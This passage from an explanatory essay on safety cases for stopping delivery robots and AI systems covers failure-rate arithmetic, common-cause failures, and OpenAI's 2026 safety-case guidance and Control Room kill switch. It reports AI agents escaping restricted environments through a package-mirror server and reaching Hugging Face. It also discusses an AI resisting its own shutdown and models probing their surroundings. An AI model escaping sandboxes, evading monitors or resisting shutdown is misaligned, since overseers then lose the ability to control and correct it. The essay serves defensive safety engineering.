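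Monthly tests reduce the average failure probability per robot to 0.0042, so on average the fleet has less than one dead unit. Even then, all 200 robots would stop only about 43% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require a failure probability of about 0.00005 per robot. A more realistic claim is that a robot whose unit works will stop within 3 seconds, and that an employee can catch up with any robot the console shows as still moving and pull out its battery plug within perhaps 20 minutes. The 20-minute figure needs its own evidence, such as timed trials from the depot to the farthest street.

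More frequent tests help only with faults that the test can find. Suppose the monthly test misses one fault in ten, perhaps because technicians do it on dry ground and the brakes slip only in the wet. The missed faults accumulate at 0.01 a year. If a unit stays in service for eight years, they add an average of 0.01 × 8/2 = 0.04 to the probability of failure on demand. The total is then about 0.044, only slightly better than with a thorough test once a year.

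### What a second stop unit adds

The operator could fit a second stop unit with its own receiver and relay, wired so that either unit alone can cut the motor power. (The ordinary stop command through the driving software can't serve as the second path in this case, because the top claim has to hold when the update channel has failed.)

Let *b* be the share of each unit's dangerous failures that have a common cause and disable both units at once. The remaining share, 1 − *b*, affects one unit at a time.

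Average probability that both fail = ((1 − *b*)λ*T*)²/3 + *b*λ*T*/2

The first term covers separate failures. At time *t*, the chance that both units have failed separately is ((1 − *b*)λ*t*)², and the average of *t*² over the interval is *T*²/3. Squaring the average for one unit would give a quarter instead of a third, which is too low because both units are more likely to be broken late in the year. The second term covers common-cause failures, which affect the pair just as they would a single unit.

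| *b* | Separate failures | Common-cause failures | Total | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0033 | 0 | 0.0033 | 15 times |
| 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 | 9 times |
| 0.2 | 0.0021 | 0.0100 | 0.0121 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.0250 | 0.0258 | 2 times |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

With *b* at 0.05, adding the second unit cuts the rate of failed stops by a factor of nine, but with *b* at 0.5 it only halves the rate. *b* depends on how much the two units share, including keys, code and maintenance staff. Engineers usually estimate it by scoring the design against a checklist, because common-cause failures are too rare in any one installation to measure it directly.

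The second unit may also be poor value. If the fleet has one real emergency a year and each missed stop costs £20,000, a second unit with *b* at 0.05 saves about £890 a year, less than £5 per robot. Testing the existing unit every month saves slightly more, before the cost of the tests. This conclusion changes if a missed stop could kill someone.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Having two companies that have never met write the software for the two units does not by itself justify setting *b* close to zero. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 programs for an imaginary missile-defence system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether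 to launch an interceptor. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in only about 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed together. Some of the students had made equivalent mistakes, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

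Their result is evidence against assuming that programs fail independently, but a second program can still be useful. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test about 1.8% of the time, compared with about 0.05% if failures were independent. Joint failures were therefore about 36 times more common than independence predicts, but two programs were still more than 50 times less likely to fail together than a single program was to fail.

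An operator can't use 1.8% as the value of *b*, because the experiment covered student programs for a single problem and the two stop units also share a battery, a set of technicians and the weather. But the experiment suggests that two manufacturers working from the same written requirement will probably both make mistakes where the requirement is vague or the task is awkward, such as when a stop command arrives while the unit is restarting. Those cases need more tests than the easy ones.

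### Failures that do not happen by chance

A harder objection is that all of these figures describe faults that occur by chance, whereas an attacker, or an AI that works against its own shutdown, can choose when to cause one.

The average of 0.05 is correct only if emergencies occur independently of whether the stop is working. An attacker who could read the maintenance records might learn which ten robots had a dead unit and take over those ten, where the stop's probability of failure is 1. An attacker who found a flaw in the receiver could disable all 200 units in an afternoon, a risk that could not be predicted from years of failure records.

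Conitzer raises a similar difficulty about AI. If developers plan to shut a system down once they find it dangerously capable, a system with the goal of preserving itself may by then be able to prevent the shutdown. This argument also rests on the assumptions about an AI's goals that Thorstad questions. The robot operator doesn't have to settle that dispute, because human attackers are reason enough to take the objection seriously.

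The best way to make the safety case is to argue from what an attacker cannot reach. The operator assumes that an attacker already controls the whole update channel and the driving software on every robot. It then lists what the attacker could read, what they could change and whom they could mislead, and tries to show that the kill path depends on nothing in the list. The operator doesn't need to estimate how likely an attack is.

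Much of the argument holds for the robots. The one-way wire from the stop unit keeps the driving software out of that unit, and an attacker at the supplier has none of the operator's keys. The maintenance records should be kept on the operator's own computer, so that someone who broke into the supplier could not look up which units are broken.

The brakes are less well protected, because hostile driving software could wear them out with repeated hard braking. The stop unit can detect the wear if it records how far the wheels turn after each stop command. The dispatcher is even easier to deceive, because the camera pictures come through the supplier's server. An attacker could send a recording of an empty pavement while a robot was pushing people into the road. The operator therefore needs a source of warnings outside the attacker's control, such as calls from passers-by or an employee who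 walks the routes.

An operator can also be wrong about what an adversary can reach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the agents in the July 2026 incident got onto the internet by exploiting an unknown vulnerability in a server inside OpenAI that stored copies of software packages. Such a server supports the agents' work, so a search for forbidden connections could easily miss it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the lesson that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems.

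For the same reason, evidence about reach can go out of date when a more capable model arrives. After a persistent model kept looking for weaknesses in its surroundings, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If the office agent's supplier announces a new model, the firm should test whether the new model can get past the firewall and reopen the proxy in a copy of the system. The missing wire in the robots is more durable evidence than a firewall because no model can send a signal along a wire that doesn't exist.

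The safety case should present the failure rate for chance faults separately from the argument about reach. Combining them would require guessing the probability of an attack, and the result would look far more precise than that guess.

### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, long before any customer uses the model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results it achieves, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models.) Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new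 level of capability brings its own complexity.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several technical safeguards. Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, and should also attack every service the model could touch, such as an internet cache. They should store records of the agents' actions where nobody can edit them. A live monitor should be able to alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

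In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi summarises the operational requirements. Before a run, staff write down how it might go wrong, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist must approve it. The developer must be able to pause the run and roll it back, and must fully describe the remaining risks.

thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is the reliance on enumeration, since a list of known risks can't include the ones nobody has thought of. A list of safeguards also lacks an argument that they are sufficient together, which is the part of a safety case that takes the most work. thezvi would add a rule that an attempt at misbehaviour counts as an incident even if something blocked it. The rule would suit a kill path too. If the office agent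 tries to change the firewall and fails, the firewall has passed a test, but the firm can no longer claim that the agent wouldn't try.

According to The Indian Express, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models in use. The operator of the delivery robots can therefore borrow the guidelines' structure but will find little in them about stopping a robot.

### A stop that requires a safety case

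In November 2026 OpenAI connected its safety cases to a working mechanism for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job involving agents must be linked to an approved safety case.

Each job gets an identification number from Control Room and sends it with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects its requests if someone has terminated it. There are too many requests to check each one separately, so the engine can reuse a stored answer for up to 35 seconds. In effect, each job has a very short lease. If Control Room itself fails, the engine rejects all requests, which is safe for research but halts every job at once.

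OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers change the code of individual jobs often and in many places. The robot operator has the same reason for keeping its stop out of the driving software, which changes every week.

Control Room still has gaps as evidence for a safety case. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a terminated job's own program may keep running, although it can get nothing more from the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the stop, or how many stops were caused by false alarms. An outside reader would also want to know who can change Control Room's code and whether a faulty change could make it approve everything.

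The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop, but much of the delay may come before that. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity. A stop could therefore take just over an hour, including the 35 seconds, and still meet every target.

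OpenAI was faster in practice when a model reached the live internet in September. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also tested its improved monitoring on a simulation of the July incident. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The simulation is useful evidence that OpenAI has closed a known gap, but weaker evidence about the next incident, because the people who improved the monitoring knew what had happened in July.

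### Who checks the case

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in approving it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
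- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

All four claims are specific enough for evidence to refute them, as a safety case requires. They concern whether a model would work against its developers and whether anyone would notice. They don't cover whether a stop would work, and OpenAI would need other evidence for that.

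Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi considers the four assessors a good choice but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies should have to show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what part governments would play. The robot operator can arrange outside review before these questions are settled. For instance, it could let the city or its insurer choose an engineer to read the safety case, inspect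 a robot and order a stop on a day the engineer picks.
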